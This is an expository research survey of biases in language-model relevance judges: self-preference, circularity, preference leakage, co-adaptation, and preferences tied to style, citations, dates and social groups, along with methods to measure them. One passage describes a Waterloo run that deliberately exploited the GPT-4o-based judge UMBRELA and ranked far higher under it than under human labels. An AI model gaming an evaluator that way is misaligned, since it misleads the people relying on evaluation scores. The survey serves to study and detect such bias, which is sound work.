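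Every judge tended to score its own reranker highest and other members of its family next highest. The 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA, for example, each ranked itself first and the other second.

This design almost guarantees that a judge will prefer its own ranking. RankLLaMA sorts passages by a score, and as a judge it calls a passage relevant if the same score is above a cutoff. Every passage it accepts therefore ranks above every passage it rejects. This preference is purely circular and would occur even if the scores were random.

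The monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges each rated the other's family second best and Rank1 much lower, in some cases close to BM25. A common base model cannot explain this, because monoT5 is built on Google's T5 and RankLLaMA on Meta's Llama 2. Both learned to score passages directly from MS MARCO's labels, whereas Rank1 learned from reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 wrote about MS MARCO passages, so similar training may matter as well as model family.

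Human labels do not provide a clean baseline for Rank1. These are its scores and those of two other rerankers under NIST's labels, with the share of their top ten passages that NIST had labelled:

| Reranker | MAP, 2019 | Labelled, 2019 | MAP, 2021 | Labelled, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monoT5 3B | 0.437 | 97% | 0.306 | 96% |
| RankLLaMA 7B | 0.457 | 96% | 0.339 | 97% |
| Rank1 7B | 0.402 | 85% | 0.272 | 76% |

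On the 2021 data, about a quarter of the passages in Rank1's top ten had no label and counted as irrelevant. Meng and colleagues think many of these passages are probably relevant. If so, NIST's labels understate Rank1's quality, and the other judges underrate it by more than a comparison with those labels suggests. If not, some of its low rating is deserved. Having people label the unlabeled passages would settle this.

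### Reranking every system with the judge

What would happen if every search system used the judge? Clarke and Dietz simulated this with the 75 systems from the TREC 2024 RAG track. They sorted each system's results by UMBRELA's grades and kept the original order among passages with the same grade. They then scored the new rankings with the same UMBRELA grades and, separately, with NIST's labels. These are the values of τ between the two system rankings:

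| Systems compared | τ before reranking | τ after reranking | Pairs in opposite order after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 18% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 28% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 | about 26% |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 | 31% |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 | 70% |

Twelve systems scored above 0.95 under UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 under NIST's labels. After the reranking, the passages are in the order of UMBRELA's grades. A system then loses points under those grades only if its results lack enough of the passages that UMBRELA grades highly, so the score is a weak measure of ranking quality.

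The negative τ for the top five could be due to chance. Five systems form only ten pairs, and seven of these came out in opposite order. If the order were random, seven or more pairs would be reversed about 24% of the time. Among the top 20, τ fell only slightly, because agreement there was already weak.

Circularity may not explain the whole fall in τ among the top 60 either. Sorting every system's results by the same grades makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder for any judge to rank. With human labels for only 27 queries, two groups of assessors might also rank twelve systems differently when their scores differ by at most 0.04. The gap between 0.95 and 0.72 is therefore clearer evidence of circularity than the fall in τ, though ordinary leniency contributes to the gap.

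One run submitted to the track deliberately exploited the judge. A team from the University of Waterloo, to which Clarke belongs, collected the top 20 passages from each of 15 preliminary runs. GPT-4o, the model behind UMBRELA, graded them, and a language model then compared the highest-graded passages in pairs. The team ordered the results by these comparisons, then by grade. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under NIST's. It used a different grading prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping a judge's prompt secret may do little to prevent such exploitation.

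### The judge's signal also improves search

The main reply to these results is that the judge's grades contain a lot of information about relevance. In Clarke and Dietz's simulation, reranking with UMBRELA consistently improved the systems' scores under NIST's labels too. A system that resembles a good judge may therefore deserve much of its high score, and treating the whole score as bias would penalise a method that helps users.

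In a second run, the Waterloo team reranked the organisers' baseline with another language-model grading prompt, which moved it from ninth to fourth under NIST's human labels and from seventh to third under UMBRELA's. The team's two runs used similar methods, yet UMBRELA greatly overrated only one of them, so using a language model to grade passages does not by itself produce a large bias.

The reply supports using the judge as part of a search system more than it supports using the judge to evaluate that system. Suppose reranking with the judge raises a system's human score from 0.60 to 0.70 and its judge score from 0.75 to 0.96. The system did improve, but by less than half as much as the judge's scores indicate. A competing system with a human score of 0.72 and a judge score of 0.85 would look much worse on the judge's scores, although it is slightly better on the human scores.

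The problem grows when a system is better than its judge. Soboroff argues that letting a model write the labels makes that model the ceiling on performance. Like the system with 90 right answers in the example above, a better reranker loses points wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. Reranking with UMBRELA can therefore help someone build a search engine, but it makes UMBRELA a poor way to choose between that engine and a better one.

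### Preference passed on through training data

A system that never calls a language model related to the judge can still resemble the judge if its developers trained it on such a model's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in chatbots in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers and had the three large models judge pairs of students.

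The *preference leakage score* measures how much a student gains when its own teacher is the judge. Let W(i, j) be the win rate of model i's student when model j judges. For each student, the calculation is

gain = (W(i, i) − average) / average, where average = (W(i, i) + W(i, j)) / 2

The score is the mean gain of the two students in a pair. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does, its average win rate is 50% and its gain is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. Comparing two judges on the same students cancels out much of the effect of real differences in the students' quality.

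Here are the scores averaged over two sets of chat questions:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have similar enough preferences that neither gives its own student an advantage over the other's. A near-zero score would then mean that the two judges agree, but either could still be unfair to a third model's student.

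The effect weakened as the teacher and judge became less closely related. For Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series (GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro), and to 2.8% when they came from older series by the same companies. When the teacher was a student of the judge, the score was still 19% to 22%. Mixing in other training data reduced the effect in proportion, with no clear threshold below which it vanished.

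Judges favoured their students' responses even though their attempts to identify them were about as accurate as guessing. A small classifier, however, could tell the three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the responses to remove their style or formatting roughly halved the preference score for GPT-4o and Gemini, so these features probably account for much of the preference.

A reranker cannot pass on style in this way, because it returns passages that others wrote, but it could still learn its teacher's errors about which passages are relevant. This is a realistic concern, since developers trained RankZephyr on a language model's rankings, and Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that Microsoft retrains parts of Bing on labels from language models. Li and colleagues found a leakage score of only 5.2% when students learned from the teacher's choices between pairs of responses instead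 of from its own answers. Those choices are closer to relevance labels than the answers are, which suggests that leakage may be weaker in ranking than in chat.

One could measure this preference by training the same reranker twice, once on labels from GPT and once on labels from Gemini, and having GPT and Gemini each judge both versions. Human labels for the same results would show how much of each version's advantage is real.

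### How a valid judge can become invalid

Dietz argues that these effects will make today's evidence for model judges out of date. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its judgments with people's on existing systems, most of which do not use the judge. Good results encourage developers to build the judge into new systems, which do improve. But these new systems share the judge's signal, unlike most of those used for validation. The judge starts to give higher scores for that signal, so developers may adopt worse systems. Dietz calls this a *co-adaptation spiral*.

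Some evidence supports the early steps. UMBRELA's labels improve search results, and the organisers of the 2025 RAG track used one Qwen3 model in their baseline and another among their judges. The later steps are mostly a prediction, based on simulations and a few deliberate tests. If the prediction is right, agreement between a fixed judge and people should fall as more systems use language models.

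Meng and colleagues' results for the five Deep Learning tracks allow a rough check. When systems were scored by MAP, the τ between the system rankings from UMBRELA's labels and those from NIST's labels fell every year, from 0.95 in 2019 to 0.85 in 2023. This fits the prediction, but the queries and the collection also changed. With labels from the 14-billion-parameter Rank1, τ was 0.89 in 2019 and 0.91 in 2023, so the later tracks were not harder for every judge. A better test would add systems built with the judge to an existing track and have people label their results.

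Dietz also doubts that technical safeguards can stop the spiral, because developers can build an ensemble of judges or a set of varied prompts into a search system as easily as evaluators can use them. A companion article, *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, adds that judges from different model families still learn from much of the same text. One of Dietz's conditions for sound use is therefore a fresh comparison with human judgments in every round of evaluation.

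Some evidence suggests that safeguards can work. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) evaluates written reports by checking them against questions and answers that a language model generates from documents. The paper tests this method against Crucible, a report-writing system that borrows ideas from such judges. The combination of tying the questions to documents and using a different model family (Claude versus Llama) protected the method against circularity. However, Crucible was not built in response to these particular safeguards, and Dietz is concerned about what happens once developers adapt to them.

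Human labels can also become less reliable for evaluation if years of reuse fit systems to the opinions of a few assessors, as Parry and colleagues warn. Keeping the judgments from developers protects an evaluation. An organiser can do this by having people label new queries after the systems are submitted, but anyone can run a public model judge before the deadline.

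## Preferences for style, authority, recency and social groups

Preferring passages in one position in the prompt is an error, because position has nothing to do with merit. A preference for official sources, recent pages or calm prose is harder to classify, because it is a value judgment about what makes information good, and many searchers share it. NIST's grades mention none of these features, and UMBRELA's prompt doesn't define trustworthiness. Rewarding these features therefore builds a partial definition of good information into the model's judgments, without any instruction to do so.

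### When a feature should count

Some features of a document are part of what the searcher wants, such as the date for a news query. Others, such as references, an official source and careful layout, often accompany accurate text, so a judge that can't check the facts has some reason to use them. The writer's gender and the choice between active and passive sentences should normally not count.

Whether a source's authority or its writer's sex should affect a relevance grade depends on the query. Suppose someone searches for "can propranolol cause nightmares" (propranolol is a drug for heart conditions and anxiety). A health agency's polished page lists "sleep disturbance" as a side effect. A badly spelled forum post describes nightmares that began in the writer's first week on the drug and ended after a switch to another. The post matches the query more exactly, but one person's experience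 is weak evidence of a cause, while the agency can draw on reports from many patients. The agency's page arguably deserves the higher grade, because official status is a good sign of accuracy here. For the query "what are propranolol nightmares like", the agency's page has no answer, so its status shouldn't help it. The forum writer's sex is irrelevant to both queries, but it would matter for "propranolol side effects in women".

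How much weight a model should give a feature depends on the query. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this for company names. The team, working at Microsoft, removed the names from advertisements that people had already graded for relevance. They measured AUC, the probability that a model scores a relevant advertisement above an irrelevant one. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to predict relevance, AUC stayed at 0.814 when the query was not about a particular company, but fell from 0.804 to 0.766 when it was. Without the names, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by one or two points for both kinds of query, but the team ran that test only once. Microsoft shifted the published values by undisclosed constants, so only the differences between them are meaningful.

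### Style and tone

Scientific writing uses the passive voice more than most prose, so a judge that favours a scientific style might favour passive sentences. Yu and colleagues tested this with the rewrites described earlier and found no systematic preference in their four small judges. The test covers only one grammatical choice. It also compares overall patterns of grades, so the grades of individual passages may still have risen or fallen.

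Emotional tone has a much larger effect. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, had six models from 2023 and 2024 choose between two chatbot answers, then choose again after an edit. One edit gave an answer an emotional tone, another added an invented citation, and a third told the judge that an answer's author belonged to a particular social group. The team also repeated comparisons with no edit, to find out how often verdicts change by chance. These are the percentages of verdicts that changed:

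| Judge | Emotional tone | No edit, same questions | Invented citation | Author's identity | No edit, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.6 | 0.2 | 33.8 | 32.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 34.7 | 1.0 | 15.4 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 30.1 | 0.2 | 21.3 | 18.6 | 7.5 |
| GLM-4 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 20.4 | 21.2 | 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 34.0 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 34.9 | 0.6 | 22.1 | 17.4 | 9.6 |

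Judges mostly penalized emotional answers. They chose the better answer less often when it was emotional, and tended to choose it more often when the worse answer was emotional. Fear had the largest effect and cheerfulness the smallest. Ye and colleagues designed the test to run without human assessors, so it is unknown whether people would have marked down the same answers.

First-stage search can have a similar preference. *Writing Style Matters* (Cao, 2024) reports that most embedding models favour informal and emotive documents less, and that many tend to match queries with documents written in a similar style. A forum post by someone frightened by their nightmares could therefore rank lower before any reranker scores it.

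Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested several other aspects of style. They gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 a contentious question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". A paragraph's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which the model's answer agreed with it. They then edited paragraphs and compared the effect with that of a trivial edit, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding information or scientific references, or making the language more objective or technical, tended to have a neutral or negative effect. Opening with a statement that the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. A forum thread often has the user's question as its title, so this effect could help the post about nightmares.

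In earlier research, people gave weight to references and a neutral tone when they judged whether a web page was credible. Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and too little on such features, but they did not have people judge the same paragraphs, so the comparison is indirect. They also asked the models to rate how convincing single paragraphs were. These ratings correlated only weakly with the win rates, so they can't replace direct tests of what persuades a model.

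### Citations, sources and names

Invented citations changed more verdicts than repetition alone did for all six of Ye and colleagues' judges. The difference ranged from 1 percentage point for GPT-4 Turbo to 24 for ChatGPT. With 150 comparisons per judge, a gap of about five points or less could easily be due to chance, so the evidence is weak for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5. Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web addresses did, and the judges sometimes gave the citation as a reason for their choice.

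These results may be compatible with Wan and colleagues' finding that references did not help, because the two studies measured different things. A win rate rises only if references help more often than they hurt, while the share of changed verdicts counts changes in both directions. The tasks also differed. Ye and colleagues used pairs of answers that tended to be close in quality, where a small influence can change the verdict.

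Authority also biases people, so their ratings are not a clean standard for judging models. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people and models rated the credibility of empty New Age statements attributed to a scientist or a spiritual leader. People gave the statements an average of 4.34 when they were attributed to the scientist and 3.69 when attributed to the spiritual leader. The models favoured the spiritual leader in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt format and showed no clear preference in the other two. But they rated the spiritual leader much lower for equally empty statements in physics vocabulary. The models therefore rewarded a match between speaker and subject, while people deferred to the scientist even when the statement was meaningless. Some of the largest gaps come from a handful of prompts that the researchers repeated 301 times, with nearly the same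 reply each time.

A label that names the type of author can also affect which sources a model credits. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, had three models answer questions from search results and cite the passages they used. Only one passage held the answer. In some runs each passage carried a label saying that a human or a language model had written it, and the irrelevant passages always had the opposite label from the relevant one. The table shows how often a citation pointed to the relevant passage, as a percentage:

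| Model | Real author of relevant passage | Labelled human | No labels | Labelled machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Human | 53.4 | 51.0 | 44.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Machine | 52.7 | 47.6 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Human | 59.9 | 53.5 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Machine | 57.2 | 49.2 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4 | Human | 66.1 | 64.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4 | Machine | 65.9 | 63.3 | 59.7 |

Changing a passage's authorship label changed the result by 6 to 15 points, always in favour of the passage labelled human. Changing the real author under the same label changed it by less than 3 points. The share of correct answers also changed by less than 3 points, so the labels mainly affected which passages were cited. This preference for passages labelled human runs against some retrievers' preference for machine-written wording, and a search system could have both. Abolghasemi and colleagues tested how models cite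 passages, not how they rank them, and did not test whether people respond to the labels in the same way.

Brand names have smaller effects. Wang and colleagues replaced the company name in 878 job advertisements with the name of a large job platform or a smaller one. GPT-4o graded 59.6% of the advertisements below "good" when they carried the larger platform's name and 64.5% when they carried the smaller one's. Among six retailers, a large, well-known one received the fewest "bad" grades from GPT-4o, but another received slightly fewer "bad" and "fair" grades combined. The Qwen model favoured a different retailer, so fame alone does not explain the differences.

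### False publication dates

Search engines often rank recent pages higher, and website owners can renew a page's date by fixing a typo. This trick will also work on rerankers if they favour recent dates regardless of the query. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on the 2021 and 2022 Deep Learning tracks. Each model reranked BM25's top 100 passages, then reranked them again after the team added false dates one year apart, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one.

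In a further test on the 2021 data, four open models chose between two passages with the same NIST grade. The team dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, then asked again. These are the results:

| Model | Average places moved, 2021 | Average places moved, 2022 | Top ten newer by (years), 2021 | Top ten newer by (years), 2022 | Choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 | not tested |
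| GPT-4 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.5 | 3.7 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo moved one passage 95 places, the largest move of any passage. Changes to the top ten were small by comparison. Replacing the tenth passage with the 58th is enough to make the top ten 4.8 years newer on average.

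Fang and colleagues conclude that all seven models favour recent content and that larger models do so less, but their design cannot distinguish a preference for new text from instability. The top ten passages start with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them makes the top ten newer. Random reordering would also make the bottom of the list older and leave the middle about the same, as the team found. In the pairwise test, the recent date always went to the passage the model had rejected, so every reversal counted as a preference for new text.

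The reversal rates are therefore upper limits on the effect of the dates. A control could give the new date to the passage the model already preferred. If reversals became much rarer, the drop would measure the preference for recent text. More plausible dates would also help, since a date of 1926 is a good reason to distrust a web passage. Fang and colleagues did not have people rank the dated passages.

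### Mainstream topics and self-contained text

Retrievers can learn to favour whole kinds of document. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026), in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, call this a *relevance prior*, the probability that a document is relevant to some query, judged from the document alone. To estimate it, they trained a simple classifier to tell documents labelled relevant from other documents, using only the numbers with which a retriever represents each one. They then compared the prior with a document's *findability*:

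findability = average of 1/rank over the queries for which the document is relevant

A document ranked below 100th place for a query scores zero for that query. A document that ranks first for one query and fourth for another has a findability of (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625.

For three strong embedding retrievers, relevant documents with a low prior were harder to find on most datasets. BM25, which does not learn from relevance labels, showed no consistent pattern. The three retrievers' priors also had correlations of 0.49 to 0.69 with one another. To describe what the retrievers favour, the team had a language model compare documents with high and low priors. Another model then used each description to sort unseen documents into the two groups, where guessing would be right half the time:

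| Collection | High prior | Low prior | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | Full explanations | Fragments and isolated facts | 78% |
| Stack Exchange answers | Theory | Step-by-step practical guides | 74% |
| MS MARCO web pages | Clean educational text | Badly formatted, disjointed or commercial text | 69% |
| Scientific abstracts | Health and behaviour, with headed sections | Technical and mathematical fields, in one paragraph | 59% |

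The bias may come from the training data. In one dataset, people wrote queries from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, so the passages labelled relevant were mostly introductions. In another, the queries came from heavily visited articles, which favoured well-known subjects. Documents outside these groups were often unlabelled rather than irrelevant.

Valentini and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They put a meaningless tag on 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the others, then trained two small retrievers. Relevant documents without the tag became harder for these retrievers to find. This shows that a prior can reduce findability, but not that it does so in the three deployed retrievers. To test those, the team matched high-prior Wikipedia paragraphs with low-prior ones that were similar in length and other features, and generated queries for both. The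 retrievers still found the high-prior paragraphs more easily, and the gap was considerably smaller for BM25.

Some of these preferences are useful, since badly formatted commercial pages rarely answer a question. But the preferences also disadvantage practical guides and passages from the middle of an article, which can be as relevant as an introduction. The post about nightmares is probably among the documents that are harder to find. Valentini and colleagues did not test rerankers, but a reranker cannot promote a post that first-stage retrieval has missed.

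### Gender, race and language

Small preferences between groups can have large effects on who gets seen. *Exposure* measures this visibility by giving each result a weight that falls with its rank. Suppose ten pages are equally relevant, five by women and five by men, and a slight preference puts the men's pages first. With the weights that NDCG uses, the men get 65% of the exposure and the women 35%. NDCG is the same in any order because the pages are equally relevant, so a standard evaluation would not reveal the problem.

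*Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (Wang et al., 2024), an early benchmark, tested rankers with both queries and documents related to social groups. According to a later survey, *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), the benchmark showed that both language models and older neural rankers preferred queries associated with women and with Europeans.

More recent evidence comes from Wang and colleagues' advertising study. They kept an advertisement fixed and changed only the group named in the query, as in "jobs for females" and "jobs for males". The job is the same, so the predicted relevance should be too. These are the predictions of their Qwen model:

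| Group in the query | Engineering job | Nursing job |
|---|---|---|
| Males | 0.867 | 0.246 |
| Females | 0.270 | 0.871 |
| Women | 0.369 | 0.862 |

The gap between "males" and "females" for the engineering job is six times the gap between "females" and "women", so wording alone is unlikely to explain the gender gap. Wording mattered far more for age. The engineering job scored 0.106 for "middle-aged/older adults", 0.373 for "young adults" and 0.893 for "people aged 22 to 35", so the gap between older and younger people was either 0.27 or 0.79, depending on which term described the younger group.

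GPT-4o showed the same stereotypes about engineering and nursing, but it differed from the Qwen model on race. For the engineering job and luxury housing, the Qwen model predicted lower relevance when the query referred to Black people than when it referred to White people, while GPT-4o gave the query about Black people better grades. Wang and colleagues selected GPT-4o's cases because the differences were large, and altered the counts for confidentiality, so the cases don't show how common such differences are. They collected no human labels for these queries.

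The language of the text can also affect the label. On repeated runs with the same English text, GPT-4o gave the same label 94.6% of the time. Its labels for translated text matched the English ones 83.7% of the time for Chinese and 81.8% for Finnish. GPT-4o judged the Chinese versions more leniently than the Finnish ones, while the Qwen model did the opposite. Translation errors may explain some of the changes.

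Whether a test detects gender bias can depend on the language's grammar. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) compared how embedding models ranked pairs of texts that differed only in gendered wording. In English and Dutch, the top ten stayed the same. In French, the E5 model moved texts by 525 places on average, almost always in the same direction, though mostly at ranks far below those a recruiter would read. French and Spanish job titles usually mark gender, while many English and Dutch ones do not, so the edit may have changed little in the English and Dutch texts. The stable English rankings are therefore weak evidence of fairness. Arctic Embed, which had the best ranking quality, showed little preference for either direction in any language, although it still moved French and Spanish texts by more than 100 places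 on average.

*Towards FairRAG* (2026) compared an ordinary ranker with several that manage exposure, and women's share of exposure differed significantly between the rankers. Measured usefulness was 86.5% with the ordinary ranker, 87.5% with one that forced exposure, and 77.9% with one that chose partly at random.

### Judges with an assigned personality

A prompt can also change a judge's general attitude without changing the definition of relevance. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with an ordinary prompt and with ten prompts that told them to act as assessors high or low in one of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models graded passages from the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks and the LLMJudge collection, and reported their confidence in each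 grade.

Low agreeableness most consistently brought the grades closest to human labels. On the 2019 data, it raised GPT-4o-mini's κ from 0.236 to 0.264, or from 0.246 to 0.283 when the model reasoned step by step. On LLMJudge, it raised DeepSeek-V3's κ from 0.275 to 0.308. Other traits helped only some models. High neuroticism, for example, raised Llama 3 8B's κ on the 2020 data from 0.064 to 0.139, which is still poor.

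The team suggests that a critical attitude helps a model tell the grades apart. A simpler explanation is that a model prompted to be disagreeable gives lower grades, which would offset the leniency described earlier. Comparing this prompt with a plain instruction to grade strictly would help separate the two explanations. The result does not show that disagreeable people make better assessors, because the study compared the models with existing human labels and did not measure any assessor's personality.

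Personality also affected the reported confidence. Low conscientiousness gave the best balance between too much confidence in wrong grades and too little in correct ones. The team then trained a classifier on the grades and confidence scores from all eleven conditions, using human labels for 10% of the 2021 data. On the other 90%, it did better than the best single personality, and removing the confidence scores made it worse. But unlike the single-personality judges, the classifier had learned from human labels on the same collection, which may explain part of its advantage.

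## Detecting and measuring an unstated preference

Suppose a search team suspects that its relevance judge favours bulleted lists, which the grading instructions never mention. The team needs to know whether the list itself changes the grade, and whether it affects the judge more than it affects people. Higher average grades for passages with lists would prove little, because those passages may also contain better answers.

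### Changing one feature at a time

In a *paired edit*, the team has a language model rewrite the lists in a set of passages as ordinary sentences, without changing anything else. The judge grades each version in a separate prompt, with the same query and instructions. The average difference between the two grades is the judge's sensitivity to lists. The effects of whatever the two versions share, such as their topic and answer, cancel out.

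The weak point is the rewriting, because a model often changes more than it should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE* with reward models, which score chatbot responses and, like pointwise rerankers, turn a prompt and a text into one number. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change its first letter from a vowel to a consonant, or the reverse. The first letter should not affect the score, but GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, which made starting with a vowel appear to lower the score by two points.

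Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o changed the corrected review again so that it started with a vowel, and the score stayed at −5.6. Neither rewrite has typos, so comparing the two gives the right answer, zero. For a passage that has the feature to begin with, the calculation is

effect = score(feature removed, then restored) − score(feature removed)

As the team added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

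The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions. This is doubtful for length, because models tend to add details when they expand a text and drop them when they shorten it. The method also assumes that side effects change every score by the same amount, but with a four-grade judge, a passage that already has the top grade of 3 cannot gain from tidier prose. When Reber and colleagues applied the method to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than a simple comparison of long and short responses suggested.

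Removing lists from passages that have them can have a different effect from adding lists to passages that lack them, so a team should report the two results separately.

### Subtracting the human preference

A paired edit shows that a judge responds to lists, but people may find lists useful too. As with length bias, the remedy is to subtract the human preference on the same pairs from the judge's, which gives the *human-adjusted difference*. Suppose the judge and a group of people each choose between the two versions of 500 passages:

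| | People choose the list | People choose the prose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses the list | 50% | 20% | 70% |
| Judge chooses the prose | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The judge's excess preference for lists is 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points. Only the pairs on which the judge and the people disagree contribute to it (20 − 10 = 10). The standard error is √((0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10²)/500), or 2.4 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 15 points.

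Mikhailov and colleagues used this kind of comparison to measure both length bias and self-preference. In nine of 12 pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured that model's responses by 5.2 to 11.0 points. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of the older GPT-4 by 7.0, so a judge does not always favour models from its own family.

Careless annotators can make a judge's preference look different from people's when it isn't. If people really prefer the list 60% of the time but choose at random on a fifth of the pairs, their measured preference is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58%. A judge that chose the list 60% of the time, matching their real preference, would appear to have a two-point bias toward it. The comparison also fails to detect a bias that people and the judge share.

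### Crossing judges with systems

An edit cannot turn one model's text into another's while keeping everything else the same, so self-preference needs a different design. Several judges score text from several systems, and a regression separates the quality of the text, each judge's leniency and any special affinity between a judge and a system. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use this model:

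judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

- α is a constant, and δ is the judge's leniency.
- β is how strongly the judge's scores follow the human scores.
- γ is self-preference. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise.
- λ is the preference for relatives. "Family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote the text.
- η allows for differences between the qualities being scored, such as completeness and conciseness.

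A small example can be fitted by hand. Models A and B each write text, and each judges both sets. These are the average scores:

| | Text by A | Text by B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Judge A | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Judge B | 0.75 | 0.68 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, set β to 1 and leave out α, λ and η.

1. Subtract the human scores. Judge A is 0.18 too high on its own text and 0.10 too high on B's. Judge B is 0.08 too high on its own text and 0.05 too high on A's.
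2. Take each judge's excess on the other model's text as its leniency, which gives 0.10 for A and 0.05 for B.
3. Subtract leniency from the excess on the judge's own text. Self-preference is 0.08 for A and 0.03 for B.

This split depends on an assumption that can't be checked from the table. Suppose A writes in a style that both judges score 0.05 higher than people do. The same table then gives a self-preference of 0.03 for A and 0.08 for B, though the total is still 0.11. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people and judges share all biases except self-preference and family preference. With more than two judges, a researcher could relax this assumption by adding a term for each system that captures what all the judges overvalue in its text.

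Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered or summarised 596 prompts, producing 5,364 texts. Three trained people and all nine models scored each text on up to six qualities. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own text. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own text down, especially for faithfulness to the source. The Claude and GPT judges also favoured text from other models in their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between good models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-preference.

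As in Yang and colleagues' study, noise in the quality scores could produce part of this pattern by making strong models appear to favour their own text and weak ones appear to mark it down. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.28. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured its own text, though it was not among the strongest models. The results were similar when the team replaced the human scores with average scores from judges from other model families, and when it controlled for length.

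The paper counts a result as significant at the 10% level, so with nine judges, about one would reach significance by chance even if none had a self-preference. Its standard errors (White's) allow some scores to be noisier than others but do not account for many scores coming from the same prompt.

More recent judges also differ from people in ways that company names do not predict. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of responses from Arena, each with one user's vote. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. The table shows the judge's average score minus the voters' for each company's systems:

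| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba | Own company minus the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.19 | +0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.19 |

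Like Flash-Lite, all three Claude judges scored Google's systems higher than the voters did. Part of Flash-Lite's +0.16 therefore probably reflects something that most of these judges value more than voters do, rather than a preference for its own company. Similarly, Opus favoured Anthropic's systems, but Luna favoured them more than twice as much.

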